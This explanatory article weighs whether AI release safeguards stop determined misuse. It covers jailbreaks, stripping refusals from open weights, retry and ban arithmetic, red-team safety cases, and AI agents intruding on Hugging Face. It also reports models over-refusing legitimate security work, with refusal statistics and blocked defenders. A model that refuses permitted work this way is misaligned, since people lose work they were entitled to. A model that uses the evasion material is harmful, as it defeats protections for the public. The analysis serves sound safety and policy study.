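# Whether release safeguards can prevent determined misuse of AI models

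## What release safeguards are and what the guardrail comparison claims

A release safeguard is any measure that a developer attaches to a released AI model to limit harmful use. Most of these models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher or a network administrator can also help a poisoner or a hacker, and developers have trouble removing the harmful uses without damaging the legitimate ones. So they write rules of use, train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, check customers' identities, close accounts, and release their strongest models in stages.

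*Frontier Mitigations* (2025) is the developers' own catalogue of release safeguards, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies. The Forum concentrates on the worst dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. People disagree about whether the safeguards work against someone who means harm, and much of the disagreement is about a comparison between the safeguards and a physical barrier.

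### The rail at the canyon edge

People who sell or install these measures usually call them guardrails. IBM's explainer *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025) compares them to highway barriers, which keep a car from veering off course without slowing it down. McKinsey's *What are AI guardrails* makes the same comparison, and in both the driver is someone who wants to stay on the road.

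A common variant of the comparison puts the rail at the edge of a canyon, where it protects visitors who stumble or lean out too far for a photograph but does little to stop anyone who wants to climb over it. The implied claim about AI is that safeguards keep ordinary users out of trouble, but anyone who intends misuse gets past them. Sander Schulhoff, a researcher who runs competitions in attacking AI systems, holds a strong form of the second part of this claim. In Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, he argues that the guardrails companies buy do not work, though these add-on products are a narrower category than all the safeguards a developer can use.

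dxw's *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?* (2026) recounts a staff debate at a digital agency over whether to drop the word "guardrail". The objectors pointed out that a rail on a cliff is predictable, and when it fails, an inspector can usually see where and why. An AI guardrail may be only an instruction that the model follows most of the time, and nobody knows precisely how often it fails. The defenders replied that physical rails are imperfect too, since people can duck under or climb over a balcony rail, and that engineers improved them over the years.

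The comparison has other weaknesses that matter more for determined misuse. A person who climbs a canyon rail mostly endangers himself, whereas a person who misuses a model endangers others, so a single success can do far more harm. A steel rail also works without anyone having to guess a visitor's purpose, while a model has to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones, and the same words may come from a nurse or a murderer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argues more generally that the model lacks the context needed to judge misuse correctly. One difference favours the developer, which can update its safeguards overnight once it learns how someone got past them.

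The comparison also assumes that climbing is easy. Canyon rails are low because visitors want the view, but other barriers, such as prison fences, are built to be hard to climb. A barrier that can be climbed may still stop nearly everyone, or it may stop almost no one. Researchers have measured how many determined people real structures turn back.

### Kinds of safeguard

The simplest safeguard is a usage restriction, a written rule in a licence or terms of service on what people may use a model for. For example, anyone can download the weights, data and code of BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community, but the licence restricts their use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the evidence. Such a rule does not block misuse by itself. Honest users can see from it what is prohibited, and the developer has grounds to act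 against those who break it.

Refusal training changes the model's own behaviour. The developer collects examples of the behaviour it wants, such as declining to explain how to build a bomb, and trains the model to imitate them. It may then have people or other AI systems rate the model's answers and reward the better ones. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place. Training can also make the model too cautious, so that it refuses legitimate medical questions. Harmless requests that a safeguard blocks are called false positives.

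A filter, or classifier, is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote rules on permitted and forbidden content, used an AI model to generate training examples from those rules, and trained filters on the examples. A filter of this type can check an answer while the model is still producing it and stop it partway. The developer chooses how strict the filter is, and a stricter setting catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

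Access control limits who can use a model, or which version of it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a developer that might let verified medical researchers use a version that discusses pathogens more freely, for vaccine work, while the public gets a stricter one. Identity checks, regional blocks and lists of approved users are also forms of access control. These measures do not keep everyone out. Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a developer cannot fully see whether approved users share their passwords or screens with others, but still considered restricting access a useful obstacle.

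Monitoring with bans works over a longer period than a filter does. The developer keeps records of use, looks for patterns that no single request reveals, and closes accounts or, in severe cases, informs the police. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised employees review flagged content when the automated system cannot decide confidently. People judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and letting them read customers' conversations creates a privacy problem.

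Staged release expands access to a model over time. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and used the intervals to study possible harms with outside partners. Stability AI also tried a staged release in 2022, offering its image generator Stable Diffusion first on a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists staged release among the examples in the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests opening a model to vetted users first or initially not offering its parameters for download.

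Clifford wrote in *Preventing AI Misuse* that of the available methods, "none are wholly reliable," and developers largely agree. They therefore use layered defence, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. For a chatbot, a developer might combine refusal training with a filter on requests, another on answers, and a team that reviews suspicious accounts.

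### What survives when the weights are public

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model without the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer then can't control who uses the model, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, and can't impose a filter on requests or answers. A company that builds a product on the model may add its own filters, but a malicious user will leave them out; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes disabling them as trivial. The developer also can't monitor conversations, because they take place on someone else's machine.

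Usage restrictions remain in the licence, which still binds identifiable companies, and a court could enforce it against them. The restrictions are unlikely to deter someone planning a crime, because that person already risks more serious legal consequences than those for breaching a licence, and the developer will probably never learn of the breach.

Refusal training is included in a model's released weights, but attackers can remove it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. One team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Another got a comparable result with roughly a hundred training examples. Even users who retrain a model on harmless material can weaken its refusals unintentionally. Researchers also removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's customisation service, though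 there the developer can at least inspect what customers submit or shut the service down.

Staged release can delay when a model's weights become public, but nobody can make them private again afterwards. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can find a saved copy.

One measure that holds up better is filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text related to biological hazards before training. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the model resisted later attempts to teach it that material more than ten times better than models with safeguards added at the end of training. However, researchers do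 not yet know for which capabilities the method works. It also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge, and much of what helps an attacker in biology or computing also makes a model useful to everyone else.

### Who counts as determined

A determined actor is someone who wants a harmful result and keeps trying after a refusal. These people differ a great deal in what they can do, but the canyon comparison treats them all alike.

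Persistent novices have a motive and free time but little technical skill. A man who wants to poison a relative and knows no chemistry can rephrase his question, open a second account, and search for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. If all of this fails, he has few other options. He is also the person who would have received the largest capability gain from a model, meaning the increase over what he could do with other available tools.

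Skilled individuals and criminal groups can devise their own jailbreaks or run an altered open-weight model on rented computers. A ransomware gang already knows how to break into companies and mostly wants speed and scale from a model, so a refusal hinders it less than it would a novice.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a policy research centre's review of current practice, covers only non-state actors. That seems the right scope for judging release safeguards, because states have staff, money and patience, and some can give orders to AI companies. A government that can train, buy or steal a capable model does not need a foreign chatbot's help. Against states, the security of the weights probably matters more than what a model refuses to say.

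AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* supports splitting people by skill. It reports that attacks on hosted models have become far less likely to succeed for everyday users, while determined attackers with deep technical expertise still find ways through. But novices can also use what experts share. People shared early ChatGPT jailbreaks widely, according to the same article, and a novice who copies a working jailbreak doesn't need its inventor's ability. Nor does a novice need that ability to use an open-weight model that an expert has already stripped of its refusals and posted online. A novice's chances therefore depend partly on what experts publish and on how quickly the developer responds.

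### Four things that can happen after a refusal

Suppose a man asks a hosted model for help with software that locks a company's files for ransom, and the safeguards block him. If he gives up or never gets the software to work, the developer has prevented the harm. If he uses a cruder program and attacks one company instead of twenty, the harm is reduced. He may find a way past the safeguards three months later, or learn enough by then to do without the model, in which case the refusal only delayed him. Or he may get the same help from another model the same evening. This last outcome is an example of displacement, which means that a blocked person turns to another model, tool or method for the same end.

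The outcomes can mix. Someone who moves to a weaker model is displaced, and the harm he does may be smaller as well.

All of these cases look the same in the developer's records, which show a refused request, perhaps a closed account, and then no further activity. A company that reports how many requests it blocked or how many users it banned has shown that its safeguards were active, but measuring how much harm they prevented would require tracking what users did after they left.

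The canyon comparison also leaves out displacement. It has only one guardrail and one edge, but someone blocked by one model's safeguards can look for help from a source without them. For some kinds of help, there are many such sources.

### Counting the people stopped

A simple formula keeps the two questions apart, how hard the safeguard is to get past and what lies beyond it:

people stopped = N × (1 − p) × (1 − s)

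N is the number of people who would get harmful help from the model if it had no safeguards. The chance that one of them gets past all the safeguards, including any filter that comes after the refusal training, is p. The chance that a blocked person finds equally good help elsewhere is s.

In an invented example with N = 100, p = 0.3 and s = 0.5, the safeguards block 70 people, but half of them find the same help elsewhere, so 35 are stopped. If s is 0.9, the same safeguards stop only 7, and even perfect safeguards (p = 0) would stop just 10. Making a model harder to jailbreak therefore stops fewer additional people when s is high.

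Averages like these also hide who the stopped people are. The next table, again with invented numbers, splits the first example into two groups.

| Group | N | p | Blocked | s | Displaced | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent novices | 75 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.45 | 27 | 33 |
| Skilled individuals and criminal groups | 25 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Everyone | 100 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.5 | 35 | 35 |

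On these figures, the safeguards stop 33 of 75 determined novices and 2 of 25 skilled attackers. People will therefore judge the same safeguards effective or easy to get past depending on which group they have in mind. The formula counts each person equally, although one skilled attacker may do more damage than all the novices together. It also leaves out the harmless users whom the safeguards turn away. Because s refers to equal help, some of the 35 people counted as stopped carry on with less useful help and belong under reduced harm.

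The quantity s is closely related to marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. When s is high, dropping a safeguard adds little marginal risk, and a developer may conclude that the safeguard is not worth keeping. The report also warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one. In the formula, a developer that relaxes its safeguards because equal help exists elsewhere raises s for every other developer, since its own model becomes another source of that help.

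Both p and s change after a release. People who keep trying get more chances, and jailbreaks circulate, so p tends to rise over the following months. The developer of a hosted model can lower it again by fixing the gap, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because nobody has to install the fix. Meanwhile, s rises as other models catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. If, in the invented example, p rises from 0.3 to 0.6 over a year and s from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of people stopped falls from 35 to 4. The other 31 were delayed by up to a year, and the value of that delay depends on what everyone else did in the meantime.

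## The view that safeguards stop accidents but not intent

Some critics of release safeguards believe that they stop almost no determined people. These critics think either that p is near 1, because anyone who keeps trying gets through, or that s is near 1, because the same help is easy to download. They still credit safeguards with preventing accidents. For example, a refusal may keep a curious teenager from mixing two cleaning products, since he wouldn't put much effort into getting around it. Four arguments support this view, some stronger than others.

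### A request without its purpose

The best-known argument for this view comes from *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They accept that developers may one day fix jailbreaks, but they worry about misuse that doesn't require one. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into clicking a link or opening an attachment. The email may tell an employee that a project deadline is urgent, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal never shows to the model. A developer that wanted its model to refuse to write any phishing email would therefore have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

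Narayanan and Kapoor find that other kinds of misuse can also rely on requests that look harmless. Someone trying to make a pathogen would mostly ask about obtaining materials and keeping cells alive, as any bioengineer might. A propagandist can request accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times more than false ones did. They compare the goal of a model that nobody can misuse to that of a computer with no harmful uses, and consider both unattainable.

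The proponents of this view allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The proponents first listed non-consensual intimate images of adults as an exception too, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed. The only way for a developer to block such images is to refuse all nude images, and many do because honest users lose little by it.

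That correction is important, even though it appears in a footnote. A developer can always block a harmful use by refusing the whole category of requests it belongs to, so the argument is about how much honest users would lose. They would lose too much if a model refused to write emails, but little if it refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, since hardly anyone has a good reason to ask. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply from May 2024, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

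Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the best reply to the argument. A company that hosts a model can look at an account's whole history, which may run to hundreds of requests. A marketing firm and a phisher may ask for the same email, but their full histories are unlikely to match. If a disinformation campaign appears on social media, an analyst can match the posts to the account that generated them and treat the match as evidence of intent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of detection far easier than building safety into the model, and they think the threat of suspension or prosecution may deter some people. In 2024 they complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well such detection worked.

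Analysts usually review an account after the model has answered. Closing a spammer's account in the second week of a long campaign still prevents most of the campaign, but closing an account prevents very little if the user needed only one answer and already got it.

### One success in many tries

An attacker can try as often as he likes and may need only one success, while the developer has to block every attempt. The arithmetic looks bad for the developer. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

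1 − (1 − q)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts will succeed 63 per cent of the time, and at least one of three hundred will succeed 95 per cent of the time. A safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attempts may therefore stop very few persistent people. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, a commentary on the 2026 release of Anthropic's Fable model, argues that the basic problem with public release is that people can jailbreak guardrails. Somebody apparently did so soon after Fable's release.

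But the calculation assumes that the developer learns nothing from the failures. On a hosted model each failed attempt leaves a record. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the account closed. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

q / (q + (1 − q) × d)

If q is still 1 per cent and d is 5 per cent, an attacker with one account has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding, however many times he is willing to try. If d is 20 per cent, his chance is about 5 per cent. These numbers are invented. He can also open new accounts, and with five of them his chance in the first case rises from 17 to 60 per cent. The argument from unlimited retries therefore depends on how many accounts he can open. It applies in full to an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer, where nobody monitors his attempts.

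A single success is also enough for some harms but not others. Someone who wants one dangerous fact needs only one answer, but someone building working ransomware may need dozens. If each answer takes a hundred attempts, they have to make thousands, and they risk detection with every failure. They can avoid this only by finding a universal jailbreak, one method that unblocks a wide range of harmful answers. For large projects, how often people find universal jailbreaks therefore matters more than how often a single prompt gets past the safeguards.

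### A stopgap for a general-purpose tool

A broader argument holds that safeguards are at best temporary because the models they guard are general-purpose. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares language models to computers and pens, which nobody can guarantee against harmful use. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI systems, was opposing proposals to license the developers of powerful models. He argued that the only way to ensure nobody misuses a model is to deny everyone direct access and offer the public a narrow service such as ChatGPT instead. In his view, that gives anyone who wants power, money or a weapon a reason to get the full model. They can train one, which he estimated would cost around $100 million, or obtain the weights through bribery, blackmail or theft. Much of this has turned out not to require theft, because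 developers have deliberately published many capable models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, reaches a similar judgement without sharing Howard's enthusiasm for the technology. In January 2024 he and Katie Conrad wrote that a guardrail must be neither too restrictive nor too permissive, and that none had managed this. Marcus repeated the point in *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, during the dispute over a US directive that kept foreign nationals from using the company's latest models. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that a group of security executives had asked the government to lift the directive. Marcus blames the design of language models, which work by predicting the next fragment of text, and writes that "next-token predictors simply aren't built for safety."

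Both men set a high standard. Howard asks for a guarantee, and he is right that nobody can give one. Safeguards could still stop many people, because p may be above zero but far below 1. His alternative routes are also difficult. A novice with a grudge will not train a $100 million model or bribe an engineer to copy one, but can download open weights. The argument therefore now depends almost entirely on s, the availability of equal help elsewhere. Where open models lag in some dangerous skill, a safeguard on closed models still has some value until the open ones catch up.

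In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan now grant that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run," though it is not a complete answer when open models are only months behind.

### The safety penalty

The remaining argument is that safeguards hinder honest people more than attackers. Bianco (2026) named this problem in *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos. The penalty is the time a security team loses when guardrails meant for the general public block its work, for example when a model refuses to unscramble malicious code or explain how an attack on a software flaw works. The analyst then has to do the job by hand, possibly while the intruder is still inside the network. The attacker loses no time, because he can choose a model that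 doesn't refuse. Bianco thinks this trade-off was reasonable while closed models were far ahead in reasoning and programming, but stopped being so as open models caught up.

His main case is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a group of autonomous AI agents broke into its systems and moved between its internal networks over a weekend. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened. They had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own machines and finished the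 analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

This is a well-documented case of safeguards blocking legitimate work. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view with a hard example, since the providers' safeguards, in Hugging Face's words, "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." But it is poor evidence that safeguards fail to stop attackers. As Bianco himself explains, the intruding agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing an unreleased model with its guardrails deliberately removed. No outsider had defeated a release safeguard. Hugging Face's admirers tend to omit its statement that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

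There is also a tension in the argument, because if GLM-5.2 is good enough to make safeguards on other models pointless, defenders can download it too and avoid most of the penalty. Bianco answers that most organisations can't do what Hugging Face did. Running open models is Hugging Face's business, whereas an ordinary company would have to find the hardware, the staff and probably permission in the middle of an attack. He and Hugging Face both advise arranging a fallback model beforehand.

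Blocked work is often more mundane. Mike Loukides, who writes for the technology publisher O'Reilly, had for months used Claude to read about a dozen news sites each day and list the important articles. In 2026 Anthropic's safeguards began to block this task as a cybersecurity risk, apparently because Claude had written the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the tool's description of one site. Softening the wording fixed the problem, but only in a new session. In the old one, every request produced the same error, whatever its subject. Anthropic said in the error message that its safeguards were "intentionally broad", which allowed it to release capabilities faster.

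*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such blocks are, using 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a false positive.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
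| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| System hardening (tightening settings against attack) | 43.8% |

The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests from students who said they were authorised or on the defending team, against 11.6 per cent of other requests. When the researchers deleted the claim of authority from those requests, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent. The models refused half of the requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authority. One explanation Campbell and colleagues offer is that training has taught models to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers often make them.

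These figures come from 2024 models, and newer ones may do better or worse. The researchers also counted vague answers as refusals, which raises the total. A student who got a refusal could reword the question, although an automated defence system may not be able to. More important, the study included no requests from attackers, so while it shows that safeguards hinder defenders, it can't show that they hinder attackers less.

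When honest users far outnumber attackers, even a good filter will block more harmless questions than dangerous ones. Suppose that a model receives 100,000 security questions, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the attackers' questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest stops 95 dangerous questions and 999 harmless ones. If it wrongly blocked 12.2 per cent, the rate from the student competition, it would stop about 12,200 harmless questions. Loukides makes the underlying point with a standard result from signal processing: a filter is certain to catch every dangerous request only if it blocks everything, and certain to avoid false alarms only if it blocks nothing. Interrupting a thousand chemistry questions may be justified to stop one mass poisoning, but not to stop a few dozen spam emails.

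Developers can reduce both kinds of error by verifying who is asking. Anyone can claim to be authorised, so the claim alone is weak evidence, but a company that has checked a customer's employer and job can give that customer fuller access. The error message Loukides received included an invitation to apply for such a programme. The programme would have helped Hugging Face only if its staff had joined before the weekend of the attack and the programme covered the material they needed to submit.

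### Where the premise leads

People who think safeguards can't reliably stop intentional misuse disagree about what to do next. One camp wants developers to release models openly and let defenders use them. Howard argued in 2023 that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that threats are easier to counter when thousands of independent experts have full access. He wanted the law to govern risky applications, not model development. The Hugging Face intrusion became this camp's favourite example. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared a model to a hammer in his July 2026 letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. He argued that a hammer's maker can do only so much to make it safe, and the rest depends on the person holding it. He still wants models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts.

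Hugging Face's founders, whose business is open models, drew the same lesson. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued for open AI at the UN Security Council, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文* summarises two proposals that his co-founder Thomas Wolf made in the *Financial Times*: developers should share their safety research publicly, and the community should build open-weight models for defence and deploy them widely before the next attack.

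Openness works best where defenders can act on the information a model provides. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff cannot, and a population exposed to a new pathogen has to wait for a vaccine. Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because models cause harm only when they are used. OpenAI's test in July was a use in some sense, but it took place before any release, and a rule that applied only to applications sold to the public would not have covered it.

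Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put controls downstream, where an attacker has to use what the model gave him. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work equally well on messages written by people. In biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. In computing, they want payments for people who report flaws, and AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. They point to automated tools for finding software flaws, which have been freely available for years and have outperformed any unaided human. Defenders had these tools too, along with better access to their own systems, and made them a standard part of defence.

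Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers had the upper hand for a while in the early years of the internet, when fifteen-year-olds took down major shopping sites. Downstream defences also need money and cooperation from many institutions, and they doubt that the US government is good at arranging either. Some harms have no downstream stage at which someone can intervene. In work they cited in 2024, the extra risk from open models was low for finding software flaws but substantial for non-consensual intimate images, where the picture itself causes the harm. The estimate for software flaws is due for revision, because in July AI agents carried out a long intrusion by themselves.

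Others conclude that public models should not have dangerous capabilities at all. Marcus argues that we must either curtail language models until something better replaces them or live with the consequences. A narrower approach removes only the dangerous capabilities and leaves most of the model intact. The Frontier Model Forum lists three techniques for this: removing dangerous material from the training data, making a finished model unlearn specific knowledge, and distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. These techniques reduce N in the formula, the number of people who could get harmful help from the model, and leave much less for a jailbreak to unlock.

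Removing a dangerous capability from a model also takes it away from defenders. GLM-5.2 could reconstruct the Hugging Face intrusion because it could interpret attack code, and a model that had never learned about such code would have been useless to the investigators even if it refused nothing. The case for removal is therefore stronger for knowledge that few honest people need, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, than for most of computer security. Removing a capability from one model also does nothing about rival models that keep it. *Position* (2026) treats limiting a model's capabilities as a separate goal from training it to behave well. It finds that methods that act on the training data, on the model's internal workings or on its inputs and outputs each have characteristic weaknesses when used alone, and it recommends using all of them together, including guardrails.

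## The view that layered safeguards can stop most determined people

Developers accept much of the critics' premise. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* admits that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. But developers and many safeguard researchers argue that someone who faces several imperfect safeguards at once has to spend so much time and money, and leaves so many traces, that he will usually give up or lose his account before he finishes. In the formula, p is never zero, but it can be well below 1 for most people.

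Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) applies this reasoning to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wanted to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, detect any that people found, and use what it learned to strengthen its filters. OpenAI had a similar plan for ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can browse the web and run code. According to Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, a commentary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and ran automated checks on biology conversations. Software and staff also looked for violations serious enough to suspend an account, and the company prepared to fix gaps quickly. In such a system, a filter only has to slow people down enough for the monitoring to catch them.

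### Many answers instead of one

Anthropic's filters often block commonly available single facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent, but the company says that this is not their purpose. The biosecurity experts it consulted judged that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and usually includes at least one step where people get stuck. A model would therefore help mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period. OpenAI's research, as Teran describes it, suggested that the questioning would take weeks or months.

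This changes the arithmetic of retries. The chance of succeeding before a ban, q / (q + (1 − q) × d), applies to a single answer. For a project that needs n answers, each obtained separately, it becomes

[q / (q + (1 − q) × d)]^n

Suppose an attacker gets an answer on 20 per cent of his attempts, and 2 per cent of his failed attempts get him banned. He has a 93 per cent chance of getting one answer before a ban. If he needs 40 answers, his chance of getting them all falls to 5 per cent. The safeguards would therefore look strong in a test of a whole project, even if they looked useless in a test with one forbidden question.

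But a ban doesn't erase the answers he already has. If he can open a new account every time, he will need about four accounts on average to collect all 40 answers. A universal jailbreak would help him even more by bringing q close to 1, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an early test of the company's filters in which none of the 183 participants managed to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak.

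A person seeking to misuse a model also needs its answers to be correct. Anthropic's testers found that some jailbreaks make the model much less capable, so a person who gets past the filters may receive poor advice. Even an unprotected model makes mistakes. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on the product, describes seven experts who each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse. They rated it highly, but found wrong details that could set back someone with some experience by months and cost thousands of dollars. A novice would have trouble telling which answers were wrong. This obstacle comes from the model's errors, though, not from any safeguard, and the more accurate models released since 2025 have probably reduced it.

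### From repeated attempts to a ban

One suspicious request is weak evidence of an attack, since a student or a novelist might have sent it, but an attacker who keeps trying becomes easier to identify. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that a filter flags a planner's requests 50 times as often as an honest user's. After one flag, the odds are still 200 to 1 that the user is honest. After two, they are 4 to 1. After three, they are about 12 to 1 that the user is planning an attack.

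OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the prohibited uses, alongside weapons development, so the company can close a user's account even if every attempt failed. Anthropic checks conversations afterwards with classifiers that are slower but more accurate than its real-time ones and can detect jailbreaks that the faster filters missed.

Many people use a model through another company's app, which complicates bans. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for companies that build on its models, says that OpenAI can block an individual user's identifier from all future requests to GPT-5. A company whose users repeatedly violate the rules can lose access. The guide asks companies to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so OpenAI relies on them for part of the enforcement.

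The calculation with three flags assumes that each flag is independent evidence, which is often wrong. A virologist who studies dangerous viruses may trigger the filter every day for the same innocent reason, so the developer learns little more from her tenth flag than from her first. A human reviewer can check what she is doing. Anthropic also exempts organisations it has vetted from some of its filters, but continues to monitor them. Without such arrangements, banning people for repeated flags would affect legitimate specialists most.

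In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic disrupted every case of misuse described in its September 2026 threat report. Those disruptions are evidence that monitoring catches some people, but a company can only report the cases it noticed.

### How the example safety case works

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether its safeguards make misuse hard enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out how a hypothetical developer could find out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a hosted assistant that, without safeguards, could give novices real help with some way of causing large-scale harm. The developer has to show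 that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more expected harm than a fixed threshold, T.

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer in their example uses refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, bans and reports to the police. It pays people who report jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the filters against the jailbreaks it has found.

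The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Specialists write requests that represent the steps of a harmful project. A red team, paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. The red-teamers can reword requests or split them up, start with the easiest, and look for published jailbreaks. Each answer is scored from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. The results give a curve for each red-teamer that relates hours spent to the number of requests fulfilled.

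Real bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer tests bans separately. When a red-teamer does something that would have got his account banned, the developer tells him so and adds time to his total. A second team measures how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use. During the test, the developer makes patches after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, because the experts in the example judge that a novice could not benefit from more than three answers a day. The red-teamers should be more competent than the average novice and earn more when they succeed. They should not own shares in the company, since shareholders would gain from a release.

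Next, the developer works out how many novices would give up. Experts estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version. The developer adds the delay that the red team measured. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests with the unprotected assistant, and r/Q + E(r) days with the protected one, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. Progress that takes one month with the unprotected assistant may take four with the protected one, so novices unwilling to spend four months would give up.

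The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how much time novices invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The integral is therefore the share of attempts that succeed. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer calculates R with the protected assistant and subtracts R without it.

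Clymer and colleagues offer a method, not an estimate for any real model, so the numbers in this table are invented. In this example, there are 20 attempts a year. Novices who last the full time have a 10 per cent chance of success, and the others have none.

| Situation | Time needed | Novices who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant not released | 200 days | 3% | 0.06 |
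| Released without safeguards | 30 days | 50% | 1.00 |
| Released with safeguards | 120 days | 8% | 0.16 |

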